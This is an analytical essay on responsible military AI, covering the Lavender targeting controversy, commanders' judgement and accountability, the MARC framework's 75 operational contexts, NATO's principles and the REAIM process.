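Roos Boer of the Dutch peace organisation PAX objects to autonomous weapons on moral grounds. She told NPO Radio 1 that such weapons should not use force against people. People can feel compassion, consider the value of a life and take responsibility when confronted with a mistake. Boer does not think AI is capable of ethics, even if people try to give it such values.

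The best reply is that when software only gives advice, a person still decides. Marc Derksen, whose company supplies drone software to the Dutch military, said in the same report that his drones cannot make decisions autonomously and always operate under meaningful human control. Boer welcomed this. PAX's objection therefore applies to decision support only when human approval has become a formality. The armed forces can prevent that by giving people enough time and information to refuse.

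Derksen also argues that destroying targets faster can break an enemy's will to fight and shorten a war. A shorter war could spare many lives. But Derksen has a commercial interest in this argument, and the report contains no example of a war that AI shortened.

Woodcock and Rehak object on legal grounds even to tools that leave a person in the process. They argue that the use of Lavender systematically violates international humanitarian law, the law that limits how armed forces fight, and call for the immediate shutdown of such systems. Woodcock points out that Lavender works at an early stage and does not carry out attacks. Its output passes through other systems into attack plans for aircraft, artillery, drones or ground troops.

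This is the part of the process that Meerveld and colleagues wanted the debate to include. The law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to do everything feasible to verify their targets. A score like Lavender's measures how closely someone resembles a fighter, not whether they are one. A fighter's brother may have many of the same contacts and visit the same buildings without ever taking part in the fighting.

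A defender of decision support could answer that the harm came from the Israeli military's choices about which data to use, where to set the threshold and how much to check each name. This argument has some merit. *From Democracies to Autocracies* blames loose definitions of a military target as well as the error margin, and Human Rights Watch notes that only some of the automated tools Israel has used in Gaza involve AI. A cautious army could use similar software to decide which cases need further investigation, without treating a high score as permission to attack.

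But the software also made those choices easier to carry out, because no staff could score every person in Gaza without automation. When armed forces choose tools, they also have to consider the conditions in which they will use them, including political pressure to find more targets. The defence shows that decision support need not lead to the same result as Lavender, but not that good intentions will prevent that result.

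Other critics worry about commanders' judgement. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), Woodcock explains that the law contains deliberately open standards. A commander must take "feasible precautions" and avoid "excessive" harm to civilians, and must judge what those words require in each case. AI can influence that judgement. For example, if a system estimates that an attack will kill four civilians, the commander may concentrate on whether four is too many and pay less attention to whether the estimate left out people sheltering in a basement.

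Commanders, however, have always based their judgements on maps, intelligence reports and staff summaries, all of which contain errors and omissions. A good AI system could show a commander something the staff missed. This is probably the best reply to the fear that AI will weaken judgement, and it fits the paper's aim of combining human and machine strengths.

Yet a commander can ask a staff officer why a report leaves something out, and the officer may admit to being unsure. Many AI systems cannot reliably answer that question. A system may also repeat the same error in every headquarters that uses it. An armed force could reduce the danger by having officers record their own assessment before they see the machine's, and by planting errors in exercises to see who catches them. It would need to do this regularly, since officers may question a system less as they get used to it.

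The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska says in the Asser Institute's *[Interview] Klaudia Klonowska* (2025) that developments in defence do not match the calls for human judgement.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Lindelauf discussed this question publicly on 2 December 2024, when he and Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of technology and ethics at Delft University of Technology, were guests on the BNR programme *De Strateeg*. The episode was about who is responsible when an AI-guided drone hits the wrong target. The written announcement from HCSS gives only that question and the guests' names; their answers are in the broadcast.

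The 2023 paper gives only part of Lindelauf's view. It stresses human control and leaders' need to understand the systems they use, which suggests that commanders should remain responsible. But it does not divide responsibility among a commander, an operator and a software developer. That division matters most when everyone has followed the rules. For example, an officer may have relied on a system that passed its tests, and the developer may have warned that it sometimes fails. If a person was in charge, investigators have someone to question, but it would be unfair to blame that person for an error that no one in the same position could have detected.

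### A duty to consider and a duty to deploy

Meerveld and colleagues switch between two claims. In their paper's title they condemn "not using" AI, and they call its use throughout the decision-making chain "feasible and necessary". In their final sentence they condemn "ignoring" what AI can do. An army that tests an AI targeting system and rejects it has decided not to use the system, but has not ignored AI.

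The weaker claim is that there is a duty to consider AI, and the three premises support it well. If a tool might prevent deaths and the cost of investigating it is modest, a defence ministry should investigate. This holds even if ignoring AI only potentially increases risk, which is all the authors claim.

A duty to deploy AI requires evidence that a particular tool leads to better results than the current method when real users work with it under realistic pressure. The comparison should include other remedies, such as a larger staff or a second team that challenges the plan, because these can also reduce bias. C2COE's *Human Oversight in AI-driven defence* (2025), an article from a NATO-accredited centre for command and control, comes close to this position. It calls AI essential to operational effectiveness but says the military must weigh each step towards automation against its ethical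 duties.

For some tools, the evidence could be strong enough to create a duty to use them. Another of the paper's examples is software that predicts engine failures. Mechanics can check its predictions by inspecting the engine, and a false alarm usually leads only to an unnecessary inspection. If the software prevented crashes, refusing to use it would be irresponsible. A target list is much harder to check, and one mistake in it can lead to the deaths of civilians.

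Some tools could also help armed forces protect civilians. Geairon (2026) writes that the law requires militaries to anticipate foreseeable harm, including indirect and cumulative effects on civilian infrastructure. A model of a city's networks might show that bombing a power station would also stop the water pumps at a hospital. If tests showed that planners foresaw more of this harm with the model than without it, a commander would need a good reason not to use it. The argument for AI is strongest here because civilians benefit directly and the benefit does not depend on finding more targets.

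Even a good test result may no longer hold after a system is updated. In D-ITP's *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026), Klonowska describes how engineers work alongside commanders and constantly update the data, models and interface, a practice she calls "tinkering". These updates help a system meet military needs, but a small change to the code can have large consequences, and militaries usually cannot test the updated system adequately.

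People also disagree over who should set the limits. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) trace this dispute to a contract disagreement between the American defence department and the AI company Anthropic in February 2026, which grew into a confrontation over the limits companies place on AI in warfare. The Dutch armed forces also depend on American software. If a supplier can change a system but the ministry cannot examine the change, the ministry may not know whether its original reasons for using the system still hold.

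## How should principles of responsible use be applied, and what is the link with REAIM?

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021, which its members have agreed to follow when they develop and use military AI:

- Lawfulness: AI must comply with national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law.
- Responsibility and accountability: people use judgement and care, and it is clear who is responsible.
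- Explainability and traceability: people can understand a system well enough for its purpose and can review how it works.
- Reliability: each system has a defined use, and testing for that use continues throughout its life.
- Governability: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
- Bias mitigation: developers and users take steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and data.

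Other governments and organisations have written similar lists. According to a policy note from HCSS (2025), states turned to such principles because no law deals specifically with military AI and they were unsure how existing law applies.

Lindelauf's group accepts NATO's principles but says they give too little guidance for specific operations. In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) argue that officers and data scientists apply the principles inconsistently because nobody has translated them into clear instructions. For example, an engineer told to make a system "explainable" does not know whether that means a confidence score on a screen or a full record for investigators.

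This complaint is fair, although so many governments needed general wording to reach agreement. NATO's reliability principle is also partly specific to context, since it ties testing to a defined use. Some countries have written more detailed rules. *Responsible by Design* (2025), the report of the Global Commission on REAIM (GC REAIM), cites a British defence directive for its detail on auditing AI systems.

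### The 75 contexts of MARC

Meerveld, Peperkamp, Šafář-Postma and Lindelauf present their solution in *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (2025). They call it the Military AI Responsibility Contextualisation (MARC) framework. It describes a military operation along three dimensions:

| Dimension | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| Domain | Land, sea, air, space, cyberspace |
| Type of operation | Offensive kinetic, offensive non-kinetic, defensive kinetic, defensive non-kinetic, service and support |
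| Phase of conflict | Peace, grey zone, high-intensity warfare |

Kinetic operations use physical force, such as a missile strike, while non-kinetic ones use other means, such as jamming a radio link. The grey zone covers hostile acts below the threshold of war, such as sabotage by a rival state. Each context combines one category from each row, so there are 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 contexts. A drone that inspects a damaged runway during a war would fall under air, service and support, and high-intensity warfare.

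The phase of conflict probably has the clearest legal effect. GC REAIM explains that human rights law governs the use of AI outside armed conflict, while humanitarian law applies during it. A tool that is lawful against enemy soldiers in a war could therefore be unlawful in a police operation at home.

### An underwater vehicle and a satellite

Meerveld and Lindelauf use transparency to show why context matters. An autonomous underwater vehicle that looks for mines works with noisy data, because currents, salinity, marine life and passing ships affect its sensors. It can only estimate how likely an object is to be a mine, and it often has to act immediately with little help from an operator. A missed mine could sink a ship. They conclude that the operator needs real-time explanations and a measure of the system's confidence, and that the vehicle needs a fail-safe.

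A satellite moves along a predictable orbit, and its operators usually have hours or days to decide whether to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. They can therefore examine the system's reasoning both before and after a manoeuvre. A collision could destroy the satellite and create debris that threatens other satellites for years. For this case, Meerveld and Lindelauf emphasise validating the model and keeping its calculations traceable, since many other parties have an interest in the result.

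The contrast is useful but a little too simple. Satellite operators know the position of debris only roughly and generally act on an estimated probability of collision, so they too have to interpret uncertain results. The important factors in both cases are the quality of the data, the time available and the damage an error could do, and the domain is only a rough guide to these. At sea, for example, a warship's crew may have seconds to respond to a missile, while a team surveying the seabed in peacetime may have weeks to study its sonar images.

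### A software agent that defends a power grid

Another of their examples is a software agent that protects an electricity grid from intruders. They classify this as a defensive, non-kinetic cyberspace operation in the grey zone. A person often cannot approve every response in time, so accountability depends more on decisions people make beforehand. These people have to design an agent that behaves predictably and be able to explain and trace what it does.

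The agent's responses must also be proportionate. An overreaction could escalate a dispute, violate another state's sovereignty or cut off electricity to civilians. Meerveld and Lindelauf therefore want the military to be transparent and to work with civilian agencies.

This helps a designer see the risks, but Meerveld and Lindelauf do not propose rules specific enough to settle the hardest choices. Suppose the agent detects an intruder at a substation that supplies a hospital. It could block the intruder's traffic, disconnect the substation's controls or disable the foreign server used in the attack. A usable rule might let the agent block traffic on its own, require human approval before it disconnects anything that supplies civilians, and forbid it to act outside the grid's network.

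They contrast cyber operations with high-intensity combat, where they believe ethical and legal standards demand full human control over weapon systems. In practice, however, more than 40 states have deployed close-in weapon systems since the 1980s, according to GC REAIM. These ship-mounted systems can detect and destroy incoming missiles autonomously. When a missile is approaching, as when a grid is under attack, a person may be too slow to approve each response. MARC puts these two cases in different contexts, although they may need much of the same guidance.

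### What MARC leaves open

MARC is therefore closer to a classification scheme than a set of rules. The MARC paper describes it as a structure for assessing each context and calls for people from several disciplines to develop it further. It can still prevent mistakes. For example, a staff that has to name the phase of conflict may notice that a tool about to be used in war has been tested only in peacetime exercises.

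Meerveld and Lindelauf also discuss detecting deepfakes and using drone swarms to observe a city. They describe the practical problems of swarms in detail, including jammed satellite navigation and operators with too much to supervise. But they do not assign either case to any of the 75 contexts.

The swarm would be hard to assign to a single category. It operates in the air, observes people on land and depends on data links that an enemy could attack through cyberspace. It might begin by supporting a patrol and then become part of an offensive kinetic operation if someone passes its images to an artillery unit.

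Meerveld and Lindelauf acknowledge that real missions cross these boundaries, and suggest combining the relevant contexts. This works if the requirements can be added together, but sometimes they will conflict. For example, investigators may want complete records from every drone, while the operators need to save battery power and keep the radio links free. Meerveld and Lindelauf give no rule for deciding which requirement should prevail. Nobody could write guidance for every combination in advance, since 75 contexts make 2,775 pairs alone.

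MARC also has no dimension for the AI system itself. A simple program with fixed rules and a large model that learned from data can fall into the same context, even though the second is usually much harder to explain and test. GC REAIM use four other criteria to decide which military uses of AI need the most attention:

- how far the use differs from civilian AI
- how much harm a failure could cause
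- how much the system depends on machine learning
- how easily a problem could spread to other systems

On these criteria, the highest priorities are command and communications, intelligence and surveillance, weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and cyber and information operations. But the Commission gives each activity one set of ratings for both peace and war, whereas MARC distinguishes between the two. A defence ministry could use the Commission's criteria to decide which systems to examine first, and MARC to check how the requirements change with the situation.

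People could also use context as an excuse. A commander in a major war could argue that there is no time for traceability, or that some bias is acceptable. Meerveld and Lindelauf do say that NATO's principles, human rights and just war norms are relevant in all their cases, and that context only affects how people apply them. MARC would be safer if it also set minimum requirements for every context, such as a named person who is accountable for the system and a record of what it did.

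It is not yet known whether MARC improves decisions. The policy note describes no exercise or operation in which a military staff used it. An inexpensive first test would be to have several teams classify the same operations separately. If they often chose different contexts, guidance written for each context would be applied as inconsistently as the principles are now.

### Incident reports and ethical discussions

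In the second half of their note, Meerveld and Lindelauf recommend two ways to fill in the contexts. One is a database of AI incidents, similar to those that aviation and cybersecurity use to learn from failures. A military version would:

- classify incidents in a standard way, so that analysts can find patterns
- separate minor failures, such as a misread sensor, from grave ones, such as an autonomous weapon that misfires
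- make reporting mandatory, following the example of the EU's AI Act
- use past incidents in simulations and training

The shared incident database is probably the note's most valuable proposal, because it would produce evidence that the debate over military AI badly lacks. If several armed forces reported that a type of drone misidentified vehicles in snow, others could test for this before buying it. Getting them to report will be difficult, since an incident can reveal a weakness to an enemy or embarrass the unit involved. The AI Act cannot compel them, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. The database would also have to leave out secret details while keeping enough information to be useful.

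The other recommendation is guidance ethics, a method for discussing the ethics of a technology with the people it concerns. Participants begin by describing a case, including its place in MARC. Military operators, planners, engineers, ethicists, lawyers and policymakers then discuss which values are at stake and use the discussion to identify possible courses of action. Meerveld and Lindelauf want to store these in an online MARC repository and revise them over time.

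Such discussions could produce the specific rules that the power grid example lacks. But the people listed are all professionals, mostly from defence and government, and none speaks for the civilians who would live under the drones or lose power if the software made a mistake. The method depends on involving those whom a technology affects, so aid workers or people who have lived through a war should also take part.

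### Responsibility over a system's life

GC REAIM assigns responsibilities at each stage of a system's life, an alternative to sorting operations by context. It uses nine stages from a framework by the standards association of the engineering body IEEE. The stages run from deciding whether to build a system, through development, purchase, testing and training, to use in the field and retirement.

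For the agent that defends the power grid, developers would have to build in a record of its actions, and testers would check whether it ever disconnected the wrong equipment. Commanders would set its limits and learn how it can fail. After an incident, reviewers would decide whether to update or retire it. Because each task belongs to someone, this approach is easier to put into practice than a list of contexts. It also accounts for systems that change after their users have approved them, which MARC's three dimensions do not cover. The Commission wants more frequent testing of systems that continue to learn, with checks after significant updates.

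The Commission also cites the political scientist Ingvild Bode, who studies how everyday military practices shape ideas of acceptable conduct. If designers and trainers get used to operators approving suggestions in a few seconds, armed forces may come to regard that as adequate control. By the time an officer asks which context applies, it may be too late to change that view.

But the stages are much the same for a logistics program as for a missile, so they do not show how strict each check should be. Including MARC's questions in the design stage of a lifecycle review would be better than using either approach alone.

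### From The Hague to A Coruña

The MARC policy note came out of the REAIM process. At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, the Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission (GC REAIM), and 58 states endorsed a Call to Action on the risks and opportunities of military AI. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, 63 states endorsed a Blueprint for Action, which outlines steps towards responsible practice.

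HCSS serves as the Commission's secretariat. Lindelauf was one of 31 members of the Commission's Expert Advisory Group, not a commissioner. The 17 commissioners and their chair, Byung-se Yun, take sole responsibility for the Commission's report, so its conclusions cannot be attributed to Lindelauf. Van den Hoven, who appeared with Lindelauf on *De Strateeg* in 2024, was a commissioner and helped draft the report. Assaad and Dorsey, who question whether AI reduces civilian harm, were on the advisory group with Lindelauf and commented on the text throughout.

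The advisers also wrote policy notes on topics they chose themselves. The British foreign ministry funded the notes, which do not represent the views of the Commission as a whole. Meerveld and Lindelauf's note appeared in May 2025, during a Commission meeting in Abu Dhabi.

The Commission published *Responsible by Design* that September. Its main idea is that developers and armed forces should build ethical and legal compliance into AI systems from the start. It recommends national policies on testing and training, a permanent international dialogue, a network of experts, and a legally binding agreement to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

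MARC had some influence on how GC REAIM describes context. The Commission writes that military uses of AI depend at least on the domain, type of activity and place on the spectrum of conflict. These are MARC's three dimensions, and a footnote credits Meerveld and Lindelauf with the framework of 75 contexts. The Commission also cites their note in support of a database on AI capabilities and their risks in different contexts.

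The influence seems to end there. The Commission does not adopt the 75 contexts, and ranks military uses by its own four criteria. Like Meerveld and Lindelauf, it recommends reporting AI incidents, but it cites other researchers for this, so the shared recommendation probably comes from the wider literature.

The Commission is also more cautious about the benefits of AI than Meerveld and colleagues, who in their 2023 paper called it irresponsible to ignore AI. It finds little evidence that using AI to identify targets reduces civilian harm, and warns that commanders who rely on software may lose the ability to judge proportionality without it.

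The Dutch government launched the Commission. Its foreign and defence ministries commented on the report during the consultation, and their ministers wrote a foreword. The defence ministries of Britain, Spain, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya also commented, as did a representative of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

The Commission hoped that the third summit would turn the Blueprint into a "Plan for Action", but support fell. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration. Neither the United States nor China signed. States can add their names after a summit, so the three totals are not strictly comparable. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents, and its decision not to sign this one may matter more than the lower total because many allies, including the Netherlands, use American military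 software.

The United Nations offers a broader forum. In December 2024, 159 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on military AI, and talks followed in Geneva in 2026. But a vote for more discussion commits a government to very little, and agreement on detailed rules will be harder to reach. A defence ministry can write requirements for the contexts in which it already uses AI, and record its own incidents, without waiting for that agreement.
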